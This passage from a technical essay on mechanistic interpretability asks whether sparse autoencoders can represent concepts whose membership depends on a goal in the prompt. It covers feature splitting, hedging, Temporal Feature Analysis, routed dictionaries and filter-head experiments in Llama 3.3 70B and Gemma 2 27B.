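In the earlier example of the fire and the hike, a single latent could pick out both members only if the model added a flag. Suppose it does, and call the flag's direction v. Let the directions for the two goals, the two items and the flag all have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. A member's activation is goal + item + v, and a non-member's is goal + item. The numbers that follow are illustrative, chosen for convenience rather than measured from any SAE.

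A dictionary with separate latents for goals, items and the flag has three active latents for a member and two for a non-member, each with the value 1. The penalties are therefore 3 and 2, and their mean is 2.5 if members and non-members are equally common.

A second dictionary could instead give each pairing of goal and item its own latent, with a decoder direction of length 1 along the whole activation. Only one latent is then active at a time, and its value is the length of the activation. That length is √3 (about 1.73) for a member and √2 (about 1.41) for a non-member, with a mean of 1.57. With suitable thresholds, both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so their training losses differ only in the penalty. The penalty is lower for the dictionary of pairs, even though none of its latents means "member".

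An intermediate version splits the flag by goal. Each goal has one latent for "this goal, and the item fits" and another for "this goal, and the item doesn't fit", while the items keep their own latents. The penalty for a member is then 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

Width pushes in the other direction. With 50 goals and 40 items, the three dictionaries compare as follows.

| Dictionary | Latents needed | Member | Non-member | Mean penalty |
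|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate goals, items and flag | 91 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Flag split by goal | 140 | 2.41 | 2 | 2.21 |
| One latent per pairing | 2,000 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

Real SAEs often have tens of thousands of latents, but those have to cover everything the model represents. A latent for a single pairing reduces the penalty more when that pairing is common, so an SAE would probably learn dedicated latents for common pairings and general latents for the rest. A general "member" latent might then exist but fail to activate on the most familiar pairings. Someone who tested it on photo albums and house fires could wrongly conclude that the SAE had no such latent.

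The example shows the direction of the penalty's effect, but not its size in practice. Some general latents seem to survive training, since Kamath and colleagues found "correct answer" latents in their SAEs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. No one appears to have checked whether those latents fail to activate on some correct answers. That would mean collecting many questions the model answers correctly, finding those where the latents don't activate on the right option, and testing whether a narrower latent influences the answer in their place.

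### Too narrow, or too sparse

Narrowing the dictionary to avoid splitting the flag leads to the opposite problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) identified in *Feature Hedging* and called hedging. When there are too few latents for the features, a latent for one feature picks up part of any correlated feature that has no latent of its own. This happens because training reduces reconstruction error, and getting two features partly right often leaves less error than getting one exactly right and ignoring the other.

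Their simplest case has two features and one latent. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the latent learned the first plus a component of the second about a quarter as large. When the second feature was less likely to occur with the first than without it, the latent learned a negative component of the second. In a dictionary with no room for a membership flag, a "passport" latent might therefore include a small component of v, and a latent for something people rarely need might include a small negative one.

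To look for hedging in language models, the researchers took a trained SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new latents then learned, the old decoder directions should move along the new ones. On Gemma 2 2B, they moved more along the new directions than along random ones at every SAE width from 128 to 65,536 latents. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer.

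Hedging contaminates both a latent's encoder and its decoder, whereas absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction clean and only makes its encoder miss some cases. A researcher who finds a "member" latent damaged by absorption could therefore still read v from its decoder and measure activations along it directly.

The number of latents active at once also affects whether an SAE recovers the correct features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from 50 known features, with an average of 11 present at a time. SAEs that used an average of 11 active latents recovered the features exactly. When the average was 18, some latents mixed features together, but many were still correct. When it was 5, every latent was a mixture, combining positive parts of features that tend to occur together with negative parts of features that tend not to.

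The SAE limited to 5 active latents had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than a dictionary with the correct directions and the same limit (4.88), so reconstruction error did not reveal the problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is too low, small changes to the correct dictionary can always reduce the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the number of active latents chosen by their method agreed with the number at which small sets of latents best detected labelled concepts.

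All of these artificial tests stipulate the true features in advance, but in a language model the true features are unknown. Shi and colleagues note that the model itself may merge correlated features, in which case a merged latent is accurate. Separate latents can also be accurate. If a model uses one direction for things to save from a fire and another for things to take on a hike, a dictionary with a latent for each has not split a flag common to both goals, because the model has none. Showing that the penalty is at fault requires independent evidence that the model has a common flag, such as a direction found from labelled activations that also works for goals not used to find it.

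### Why more splitting doesn't solve the problem

One might accept that the concept is split into pieces and hope that a large enough dictionary has a latent for every case. In the example, a researcher could count an item as a member whenever any latent for a member pairing fires. This works for the 50 goals in the table.

Latents that each fire on one pairing of goal and object fail when the goal was missing from the SAE's training data, such as choosing things for a time capsule. If the album fits this goal, its activation is capsule + album + v, where v is the flag for fitting the current goal. The latent for the album in the fire has an encoder row along fire + album + v, so it scores 3 on its own pairing and 2 on the album in the time capsule. Other members in the fire also score 2, so the latent needs a threshold of at least 2 to fire only on its own pairing, and it does not fire on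 the time capsule. The other pair latents don't fire for the same reason. A separate latent for v would fire, because the activation contains v whether or not the goal was in the training data.

In a real model, the directions for similar goals probably overlap, so a latent for fires might also respond to floods. It would then cover nearby goals too, but people can invent goals unlike anything common in the training text.

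Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, reach a related conclusion by treating a concept as a set of activations and asking when ReLU latents can separate that set from all other activations. One latent can do this only if the smallest convex shape around the members doesn't meet the smallest convex shape around the non-members. A group of latents that must all fire together needs only that no non-member lies inside the members' shape.

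In the earlier example, the album and bottle fail the first condition without a flag. They pass the second if the four directions are at right angles, but the two latents that satisfy it each rule out one particular wrong pairing, so they form another list of cases that wouldn't cover a new goal. Zhang and colleagues call splitting "not a universal solution", especially for concepts nested inside broader ones. Their results concern which latents could exist, so they set a limit on what training can achieve without showing that training reaches it.

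### Grouping the pieces afterwards

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a split concept is still in the dictionary, and that researchers only need to collect its pieces. That requires a way to tell which latents belong together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three criteria, mainly for matching latents from different SAEs.

- Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between two latents' decoder directions.
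- Activation similarity measures how far two latents fire on the same inputs. For latents with values zⱼ and zₖ, it is the average of zⱼzₖ divided by the square root of the average of zⱼ² times the average of zₖ².
- Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when a researcher removes each latent, one input at a time.

Comparing latents from two SAEs by their directions can give the opposite result from comparing them by when they fire. This is proven to be possible even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. Two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or always fire together and have directions at right angles.

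None of the three would recover "member" from the pairs in the example. The decoder directions for the album in the fire and the bottle on the hike share only the flag, so their cosine is 1/3. The album in the fire and the bottle in the fire share only the goal, but their cosine is 1/√6, or about 0.41, because the non-member's direction has fewer parts. By this measure, a member is closer to a non-member with the same goal than to a member with a different goal and item. Activation similarity is zero for any two pair latents, since they never fire on the same token. Causal similarity is also zero, because removing an inactive latent changes nothing. Removing either member latent might make the model leave that item out of its answer, but these effects occur on different inputs, and the criterion only compares effects on the same input.

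Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues (2026) recovered groups of latents for colours, days and temperatures by checking which latents activated together, where decoder similarity had failed. For shifting concepts, a researcher could count latents as active together if they activate anywhere in the same prompt. But a prompt about a fire may list both the album and the bottle, so this would group latents by goal and mix members with non-members.

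One could also compare the broken dictionary with one in which the flag is intact. Suvorikova and colleagues give each latent a mass in proportion to its average squared value, then find the best overall match between the mass in one dictionary and the mass in the other. In their idealised model of splitting, the intact latent's mass goes to its pieces in proportion to their size. This can reveal a split that individual comparisons would miss, because a flag broken into 100 equal pieces has an activation similarity of only 0.1 to each piece. But the method needs a dictionary with an intact flag, and anyone who has one could use that dictionary instead. In a full dictionary, other latents can also match the same mass, so the result may be less clean.

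A researcher could also look for parts that the decoder directions share. According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. With only 2,304 latents, about four of them active for each direction, it explained 55% of the variance. In the example, the direction for every member pairing contains v, so a second SAE might recover the flag without labels. But the second SAE is also trained under sparsity pressure, which could split the flag again. Leask and colleagues did not test whether the parts they found matched activations or affected the model's behaviour.

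If the model has a flag, the most direct way to recover it is with labels. A researcher who knows which pairings are members can average the decoder directions of their latents and subtract the average for non-members. With enough goals and items, most of what remains is v, and she can look for it in activations under a new goal. But she must already know the members for a range of goals. With those labels, she could also subtract the activations themselves, as Song and colleagues did without an SAE.

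## The view that a dictionary must take the context into account

An SAE processes each activation separately, so shuffling a text's activations after the model has produced them wouldn't change which latents fire on each one or the training loss. The third view is that this leaves out something important, because a direction's role can depend on earlier text. Its supporters want a context-conditioned dictionary, in which the latent values or the directions depend on earlier text as well as on the current activation.

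A dictionary may need to take the context into account even though attention has already brought earlier text into the current activation, for two reasons. The SAE might organise this information badly, so that no small set of latents represents it. Or the activation might not contain enough information to determine whether an item belongs to the concept. For example, if the model represents the album as irreplaceable in the same way whatever the goal is, that direction indicates a member when the goal is to save things from a fire, but not when it is to pack for a hike. Only the earlier text then distinguishes the two cases. A direction for factual truth that reversed its meaning partway through a conversation would raise the same difficulty. Most research on context-conditioned dictionaries concerns how SAEs organise information that activations already contain.

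### What the training loss assumes about neighbouring tokens

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for this view in *Priors in Time*. They interpret the SAE's training loss in terms of probabilities. The squared error measures how poorly a list of latent values z fits the activation. The sparsity penalty R measures how unlikely those values are under a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing the activation. Minimising the sum of the two finds the most probable latent values.

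Over a text of T tokens, the penalties simply add up:

λR(z₁) + λR(z₂) + … + λR(z_T)

A penalty of this kind corresponds to a prior probability proportional to e raised to minus the penalty, and a sum in the exponent becomes a product:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λR(z₁)) × e^(−λR(z₂)) × … × e^(−λR(z_T))

The prior treats the tokens as independent because each has its own factor. If a latent that represents fires is active at one word, the prior makes it no more likely to be active at the next. All the factors also have the same form, so the expected number of active latents under the prior is about the same at the five-hundredth word of a text as at the fifth.

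The same holds for all the common designs. TopK is the strictest because it allows exactly k active latents at every token. BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, fixes only the average, so the number can vary from token to token. But it still has no built-in assumption that later tokens will need more active latents.

The independence assumption is less restrictive than it may sound, because data can override a prior. A latent for French can fire on every token of a French text. The loss neither favors nor penalizes this compared with firing equally strongly on the same number of scattered tokens. If the model adds a membership flag to activations, this argument doesn't rule out an SAE learning it. The sparsity assumption is more restrictive, since a TopK SAE limits the number of active latents however much a token's activation contains.

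### When too few latents can be active

Lubana and colleagues prove that when that limit is too low, an SAE with low reconstruction error must use different latents for different activations in the same neighbourhood, however close together they are. They call this support switching. Suppose the activations near some point form a smooth surface with m dimensions. If the same K latents are active everywhere near that point, the decoder can only produce a flat region with K dimensions, which can't match the surface when K is smaller than m.

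In the simplest case, K = 1 and m = 2. One active latent can only trace a line, but the activations cover a two-dimensional patch. The SAE has to approximate the patch with several lines, and two neighbouring points may end up on different lines.

This would be a problem for shifting concepts. The album's activation may change only slightly when a prompt about a house fire becomes one about a flood. If the set of active latents changes anyway, latents that a researcher chose using fire prompts might miss the album in the flood prompt. However, the proof shows only that some latents must change, so a latent for the membership flag could stay active while latents for finer details switch.

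It is also hard to know whether K is smaller than m in a real model. Lubana and colleagues estimated the dimension of activations at each position in a text with

d = (M² − M) / (‖G‖² − M)

where M is the number of texts, G is a table of dot products between their activations at that position, each scaled to length 1, and ‖G‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If the activations are spread evenly over k directions at right angles, d is about k. In both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, d rose steadily through the text. It stayed almost constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

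This rise is good evidence against the assumption that every position needs the same number of latents. It is weaker evidence of support switching, because d counts the directions that activations use across all the texts, while m counts the directions available around a single activation. For example, a curve that winds through a hundred dimensions can have a large d even though m is 1.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on artificial data in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They combined known curved surfaces in a 128-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 512 latents on the result. A small group of latents reconstructed each surface best when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer, the SAE split each surface across unrelated groups. When more were active, many redundant latents fired at each point and became less specific.

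They also point out that an SAE with low reconstruction error must somehow preserve the geometry of the activations. It may do so by "tiling", where each latent covers one region of a surface, as when separate latents respond to different temperatures. On this account, support switching spreads information about a concept across latents without destroying it. A researcher then has to collect the pieces, which is much the same difficulty as feature splitting.

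### How much of an activation comes from earlier text

To measure how much activations depend on context, Lubana and colleagues tested how well a weighted sum of the preceding tokens' activations could reconstruct the current token's activation. With 500 preceding tokens, the sum accounted for up to 80% of the variance.

The calculation uses the current activation to choose the best proportions, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how well the earlier text predicts what comes next. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, 500 earlier activations can span more than a fifth of the dimensions, so even unrelated text would account for some of the variance. Still, the similarity between an activation and those a few tokens earlier varied with position in the text, which one would not expect if tokens were independent draws from one distribution.

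*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in ordinary SAEs, after a latent fired, later activations still contained some signal along its decoder direction. Adding a correction based on latent values from a few tokens back improved the reconstruction of the current activation, but not when the researchers trained the correction on shuffled values. Most of the fitted weights for the immediately preceding token were positive, so earlier latents kept contributing along their own directions. A latent for the current goal might therefore not fire at "album" even though the activation there still contains some of the goal's direction.

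### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation x into a part predictable from earlier text and a remainder that is new at this token. Both parts use the same dictionary D. The method has four steps.

1. An encoder turns the current activation and all earlier ones into codes, which are lists of latent values.
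2. An attention layer compares the current code with each earlier one and mixes content from the earlier codes, giving more weight to those that match best. The result is the predictable code, p.
3. The decoder turns p into a vector Dp, which the method subtracts from x.
4. A standard SAE with TopK or BatchTopK describes what is left, which gives a sparse code for the remainder, n.

Training minimises

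‖x − D(p + n)‖² + λR(n)

The penalty applies only to n, so p can have any number of active latents. The method no longer assumes that the whole activation is independent over time. It still assumes this about the remainders, an assumption that Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong.

In a prompt about a fire, the goal stays the same across items, so it should mostly fall in the predictable part. But membership can change at every item, as in "photo album, water bottle, passport", so much of a membership flag would probably end up in the remainder. The attention layer could still draw some of it from earlier members on the list.

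Removing the goal might make the flag easier to find. In the earlier example with a flag v, giving each pairing of goal and item its own latent had the lowest penalty. Suppose the attention layer removes the goal completely and leaves the flag unchanged. The remainder is item + v for a member and the item for a non-member, so pairings with the goal no longer arise.

| Dictionary for the remainder (40 items) | Latents needed | Member | Non-member | Mean penalty |
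|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate items and flag | 41 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Two latents per item, one for when it fits | 80 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.21 |

The penalty still favours splitting the flag, but only by item. A latent for "album, and it fits" would work for a time capsule as well as for a fire, even if the dictionary's training data included no time capsules, but it would not help with an item that has no latent of its own. Lubana and colleagues did not test anything like this, and a real attention layer is unlikely to remove the goal so neatly.

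A dictionary with its own attention layer also carries a risk, because that layer could in principle compute which items fit a goal even if the model had not. Training only to reconstruct activations does little to encourage this, but a membership pattern in the predictable code would still need a causal test. To check that the attention layer was not contributing too much, Lubana and colleagues trained a version without the remainder. It reconstructed activations much less accurately and showed less clear structure.

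### What the predictable part contains

They trained the method and several standard SAEs on a billion activations from around the middle of Gemma 2 2B, and all of them reconstructed the activations about equally well. On web text, for example, Temporal Feature Analysis and a BatchTopK SAE both had an error of 0.139, adjusted for the size of the activations. The version with no remainder had an error of 0.36.

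The predictable part made up 74–81% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 11–17% of the variance on its own, compared with 64–66% for the remainder. So the remainder contained most of what distinguishes one token's activation from another's, and one would expect to find the differences between the album and the bottle there too.

Lubana and colleagues then separated the activations on short stories into a slow-changing and a fast-changing signal, each with about half the total energy. They compared these signals with the different codes by measuring how closely two representations agree on which tokens are similar, where 1 is full agreement.

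| Code | Slow signal | Fast signal |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Remainder | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The standard SAEs represented some of the slow signal but mixed it with the fast one. This fits the reply that an ordinary encoder has access to context. It also suggests why context can be hard to find in an SAE's latents.

In fifty stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear boundaries between events, two tokens had much more similar predictable codes when they came from the same event. Standard SAEs mostly grouped tokens by the word itself, so every "and" had a similar code wherever it occurred. In chat transcripts, only the predictable part cleanly separated the user's words from the assistant's, even though the researchers had trained it on a model without chat training.

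Who is speaking depends on context, since either speaker can say the same word. But the speaker stays the same for a whole turn, and the event in a story also stays the same over a stretch of text. These results show that the method finds context that applies to a stretch of text, but not that it can distinguish neighbouring items under one goal.

Lubana and colleagues also ran a test closer to the level of single words, using fifty garden-path sentences and fifty less ambiguous controls. In the garden-path sentence "The old man the boat", most readers first take "man" as a noun and then have to reread it as a verb, which is less likely in a control such as "The sailors man the boat". The researchers compared the average codes for the subject, verb and object. For standard SAEs, the similarities between these phrases differed sharply between garden-path sentences and controls. For the predictable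 part, the similarities barely differed, and clustering its codes grouped the words according to the correct reading.

They take this as a sign that the predictable part represents the sentence's structure. A simpler possibility is that a code made by mixing earlier codes changes slowly, so replacing a word or two affects it less. The model also hasn't processed "the boat" when it reaches "man", so any correct reading at that point would have to be one of several it represents. A stronger test would use pairs of sentences that begin differently but share a word such as "man", and check whether the word's predictable code is noun-like in one and verb-like in the other.

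### Relations that exist only in the prompt

The most relevant experiment uses a task from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They assigned familiar but unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", to the points of a grid, a ring or a honeycomb. They then took a random walk between neighbouring points and gave a language model the words in the order visited. After enough words, the model predicted continuations that followed the layout, and the arrangement of its activations for the words had changed to match it.

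The set of words that can come after "apple" is close to a shifting concept, because its members depend entirely on the layout behind the prompt. "Sand" might belong to the set in one prompt and not in another, while keeping its ordinary meaning.

Lubana and colleagues used a three-by-three grid and walks of 500 tokens. They used principal component analysis to summarise each kind of code by the few directions along which it varied most. The predictable part clearly showed the grid, while the standard SAEs' codes and the remainder showed it only partly.

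They also tried to change the model's predictions by replacing the position in this summary, at the last word of a walk, with that of a different word. This should make the model continue from that word's point on the grid. Editing the predictable part worked for four of the nine points, and for two of those four, editing the remainder worked as well. Editing the standard SAEs' codes had essentially no effect on where the model continued.

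So an SAE can miss a relation that the model clearly uses, or at least fail to capture it in a form that these edits could reach. But the result is modest, since more than half the points did not respond and nine points are very few. The edit changed a summary of the whole code rather than a few chosen latents, so it doesn't meet the first requirement of capture. It doesn't meet the second either, because each new layout needs a new summary, and the directions found for one grid don't help locate "can come after 'apple'" in the next.

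A model may not be able to use such a layout freely either. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) compares having a model continue the walk straight away with having it apply the layout after an instruction several tokens long. The paper concludes that models have difficulty using what they have represented. For some combinations of model and layout, the arrangement formed early in the walk and then deteriorated. So a researcher who finds a clear grid in the activations still has to show that the model uses it in the task at hand.

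### Where Temporal Feature Analysis falls short

The biggest limitation for capturing concepts is that the predictable part has no short list of named latents. It uses about 2,000 dictionary directions, which vary together so closely that they are equivalent to only 20–30 independent ones. Lubana and colleagues show that the usual method of naming latents from the texts that activate them works for the remainder, where they find latents for topics such as optimism and slang, but they don't apply it to the predictable part. A researcher looking for the current goal there would have to find a direction in a dense code, probably with the help of labels, and might do just as well with the original activations.

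Training can also fail. Both parts are trained to explain the same activation, and sometimes the remainder suddenly begins to explain nearly all of it, leaving almost nothing for the predictable part. This happened rarely with Gemma but often with Llama. Training on Llama was stable after the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. The standard SAEs in the Llama comparison had not finished training, so those results are weak evidence about which method is better.

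At layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B, about four-fifths of the way through the model, the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers discard context that isn't needed to predict the next word, and that the assumptions behind standard SAEs may hold there. This complicates the case for using the method on shifting concepts, since Song and colleagues' probes for relevant objects in images worked best in the middle to late layers.

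The researchers changed a code and observed the model's behaviour only in the grid edits. The results on stories, chats and garden-path sentences all concern the shape of the codes. The researchers leave a systematic set of interventions to future work and present the method as a first example, which they expect others to improve.

### Steadier latents across neighbouring tokens

Lubana and colleagues call their method a "Temporal SAE" in the version of their paper presented at the ICLR 2026 conference. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) use the same name for a different design in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. The latter design uses context only during training. Afterwards, its encoder receives one activation at a time, as in a standard SAE.

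The design reserves a fifth of its latents for high-level features and leaves the rest for local ones such as grammar. An extra term in the loss falls when the high-level latents have similar values at neighbouring tokens and different values in other texts. The second condition stops the SAE from satisfying the first by giving every token the same values.

On Gemma 2 2B, this made little difference to reconstruction. Small groups of latents became much better at identifying the subject of an exam question and the question a token came from, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. Steering with the high-level latents was also better at changing the topic of the model's output while keeping it coherent. In a smaller model, Pythia-160m, the researchers compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour. Accuracy at identifying the source question rose by 0.11,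 and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10.

This training should help a latent that represents the current goal, but it may hurt one that represents membership. If the album fits the goal and the bottle next to it doesn't, an accurate membership latent has to change between them, while the extra term pushes high-level latents to stay the same. The local latents would have to represent membership instead, since the term doesn't apply to them. A goal latent might also stay active after the prompt moves to a new goal. When the researchers joined unrelated texts, some high-level latents kept firing after their own text had ended. They suggest that the model itself retains the earlier context.

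### Dictionaries for one domain or task

Other researchers change the SAE's training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that an SAE trained on broad text spends its limited number of latents on the most common patterns. SAEs trained on medical text had latents that were more specific and easier to interpret than Gemma Scope's medical latents. The "context" here is the choice of training data, and the earlier words in a prompt have no special role.

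Someone could apply this idea to goals by training an SAE only on prompts about fires. The goal would then be the same in every example, and the SAE could treat it as background. It might well learn a latent for things worth saving. But the training data would give no way to distinguish "fits the current goal" from "worth saving from a fire", and a latent for the second would be no use for prompts about a hike.

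In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) use "task-conditioned" in a similar sense, for SAEs trained only on reasoning prompts. They trained a separate SAE on GPT-2 Medium activations for each of three sets of questions, with 300 examples per set. Each SAE had 256 latents, 13 of them active at a time. A probe on the latents identified the type of reasoning perfectly, but they note that it may have relied on the format of the prompts.

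Their SAEs also average the activations over a whole prompt before encoding them, so a single code covers both the album and the bottle and can't mark either one. The paper then fits a graph of how latents influence one another and reports that latents with many outgoing links have large effects. The researchers measured those effects by setting values to zero in the fitted graph, without rerunning the language model, so the results don't show that the model relies on these latents.

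### Dictionaries with a router

Other designs have several dictionaries, or several sources of activations, and a router that chooses between them. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a version meant mainly to save computation. Its router uses only the current activation, which it multiplies by a learned matrix and converts into a probability for each of several small SAEs, called experts. It then sends the activation to the most probable expert.

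Even so, routing avoids the limits of applying a single threshold to the sum of goal and item. The router could send activations that contain the fire direction to one expert and those that contain the hike direction to another. The fire expert could then have a latent for irreplaceable things, and the hike expert one for things useful outdoors. This would suit a model that separates members from non-members along a different direction for each goal. It would also work for new items, unlike a latent for each pairing of goal and item. But it needs an expert for each kind of goal, and an unfamiliar goal would go to whichever expert scored highest.

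Routing could make a common flag harder to find, if the model does have one. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) reports that the experts in this design specialise too little and learn many of the same features. Several experts might each learn a copy of the flag, and a researcher would have to find every copy. The paper's own design activates two or more experts at once and keeps the strongest latents across all of them, to encourage the experts to specialise.

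*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RouteSAE, which has a single dictionary and a router that chooses between layers. The router sums each token's activations across the middle half of the model's layers, uses the total to pick a layer, and passes that layer's activation to the shared SAE. With 64 active latents on Llama 3.2 1B, RouteSAE found 22.5% more interpretable features than the standard SAEs. Unlike a crosscoder, which encodes all the layers together, it describes only one layer per token. This could be useful if the model computes membership at an early layer for simple goals and at a later one for harder goals. However, the router isn't conditioned on the goal and could just as easily pick a layer where the membership flag is missing.

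*The Router Already Knows* (2026) uses the language model's own router to select dictionaries. Many recent models have layers with a large number of expert networks, only a few of which process each token. In the model this paper describes, a layer uses eight of its 128 experts at a time. The method gives each expert its own small dictionary, available only when the router selects that expert. The selection can reflect earlier text because it depends on an activation that attention has already changed. Whether this helps with shifting concepts depends on how the model routes their members. If it sent "album" to one expert when the prompt was about a fire and to another when it was about a hike, the choice of dictionary would carry some information about membership. A common flag would also require members under very different goals to reach the same expert.

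## The view that membership is computed on demand and never stored as a feature

On the fourth view, membership is a relation between an item and a goal, and an attention head computes it only when the model needs it. The item's own activation would then contain no membership feature for an SAE to find.

One practical reason to expect models to compute membership on demand is that a list may come before the goal. A reader can't pick out the right belongings without knowing what the list is for, and marking each item for every goal that might come up would be hopeless. Storing each item's properties and deciding membership once the goal is known takes less work.

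### Moving a question from one prompt to another

The best evidence comes from Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. A typical prompt in their experiments gives a list of objects, then an instruction such as "Find the fruit", then "Answer:". In the middle layers of Llama 3.3 70B, some attention heads, called filter heads, attend from the colon mainly to the items that satisfy the instruction.

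A head's attention depends on a query at the colon and a key at each item. To find out what the query contributes, the researchers ran the model on a prompt that asked for a fruit and saved one head's query. They then ran it on a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle, and replaced the head's query with the saved one. The head stopped attending to the vehicle and attended to the fruit in the new list. So the query seems to hold the criterion "is this a fruit?" in a form that works on items from another prompt.

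Changing one head was often too weak to change the model's answer, partly because other heads worked against the change. To find heads that work together, Sharma and colleagues gave every head a switch m and set its query to

q = m × q_source + (1 − m) × q_destination

With m = 1, a head uses the query from the source prompt (the fruit prompt in the example), and with m = 0 it keeps its own query. Training on 1,024 examples raised the score of the item that fits the source question, lowered the scores of the other items and penalised the number of heads switched on. This training selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the model's total.

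The researchers then measured how often transferring the queries of all these heads made the model prefer the item that fits the source question, which they call the causality score. They selected the heads using questions about types of object and tested the same heads on other kinds of question. They repeated the whole procedure on Gemma 2 27B.

| What the question asks about | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
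|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| A person's profession | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| The country a landmark is in | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| A person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| Rhyme | 0.041 | 0.018 |

The same number of randomly chosen heads scored 0 on object types in Llama. The criterion also transferred well between languages, between single-line and bulleted lists, and to lists with up to seven wrong options.

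The high score for professions is the most impressive result, because selecting heads on fruit and vehicles should not favor ones that find actors. The heads score low on rhyme, even though Sharma and colleagues scored only examples that Llama had answered correctly. Llama must therefore find rhyming words mostly without these heads, which seem to compare meanings rather than sounds.

### What the query and the keys contain

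A saved query might contain the answer from the old prompt instead of the criterion. If that answer was "plum", the query could pick out an apple in the new list just because apples resemble plums. To rule this out, the researchers took queries from prompts that asked for a fruit when the list had none. The score was still 0.80.

To test the keys, the fruit query was transferred and the fruit's key was also swapped with an unrelated item's key. The model now chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. So the key holds the properties that the query checks for, just as the album's key in the earlier example recorded that the album was irreplaceable.

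The model also needs these heads to choose one item. When the researchers let them read only a marker at the start of the text, accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5%. Doing the same to random heads left it at 99.6%. But when they disabled the heads selected for counting, the model still counted correctly 89.8% of the time, and disabling those selected for checking whether the list contained a certain kind of thing had almost no effect. Comparing a query with keys is one way that models sort items, and not every task depends on it.

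None of the measured criteria was a goal like "save from a fire". Fruit is a fixed category, and these experiments change only which items answer the question. A goal-derived category might be harder, because the item's key must already contain the relevant property when the question arrives. When Sharma and colleagues put a line before the list telling the model to recall each person's nationality, the nationality score rose from 0.504 to 0.625. A similar line about countries raised the landmark score from 0.576 to 0.670. If, as in Barsalou's basketball example, floating comes to mind only when there is water nearby, a model that reads "basketball" in an ordinary list may not store that it floats, and a later question about what would float would have nothing in the key to match.

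### When the question comes before the list

The same study also contains some of the best evidence for a membership flag. When the question came before the list, transferring queries between prompts almost stopped working, with a score of 0.055 in Gemma 2 27B, for example. Llama's accuracy was 99.32% in both orders, so its answers showed no sign of a change in method.

Sharma and colleagues suspected that when the question came first, the model checked each item as it read it and stored the result on the item. They tested this by replacing each item's activations, at every layer, with activations for the same word in a neutral text. This should keep the item's meaning but remove any record of whether it fits the question. Accuracy fell to 46.09% when the question came first. It stayed at 96.06% when the question came last, so the replacement did little general damage.

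The researchers then tried to put a mark on the wrong item. Suppose the prompt asks for the vehicle in a list that also contains a peach. They gave the peach its activations from a run that asked for the fruit in the same list, and gave every other item its activations from a run in which it was not the answer. At the same time, they overwrote the activations at the last two tokens with those from a prompt asking for something else, one layer at a time. When they overwrote an early layer, the model consistently chose the peach, which fitted neither the original question nor the substituted one. When they overwrote a late layer, the model gave the answer already computed in the substituted prompt's run.

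This result fits the first view better than one might expect from a paper about filter heads. The model marked the peach while processing a question about fruit, then used that mark while answering a different question. So whatever part of the model reads the mark does not seem to need one made for the current question. But the researchers moved the peach's entire activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the mark is a single direction. A follow-up could compute the average difference between the activations of members and non-members, as Song and colleagues did for images, and add only that difference to the peach's activations.

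Even when the question comes first, the model uses more than the marks. Its 46% accuracy is well above chance for lists of five or six items. Queries saved from question-first prompts also worked to some extent in question-last prompts, scoring 0.398 in Llama. The model therefore still represents the criterion near the answer, although it mostly relies on the marks. For Llama 3.3 70B and these lists, that reliance when the question comes first seems to contradict the LessWrong post about "correct answer" latents, which concluded that models mainly use some other method whether the question comes first or last.

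### What a dictionary could find at each token

The results from Sharma and colleagues matter a good deal for SAEs, though the paper does not present them as an argument about SAEs. If the question comes last, the album's activation is identical whether the question is about a fire or a hike. Every latent must then have the same value in both cases, so no SAE on the item tokens can capture membership, whatever its size or training penalty. If the question comes first, the activation may contain information about membership that an SAE could learn. A researcher who tested only question-last prompts might blame the SAE for missing information that the activations did not contain.

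Word order could also leave marks out of date. Suppose a prompt mentions a fire, lists the items and then says that the trip is a hike after all. The items may still carry marks for the fire, and the model would have to ignore those marks and compare the items with the new goal. A membership latent could then be accurate about the old goal but useless for predicting the answer. If the model lists the items again while reasoning, the new tokens come after the new goal and could carry marks for the hike.

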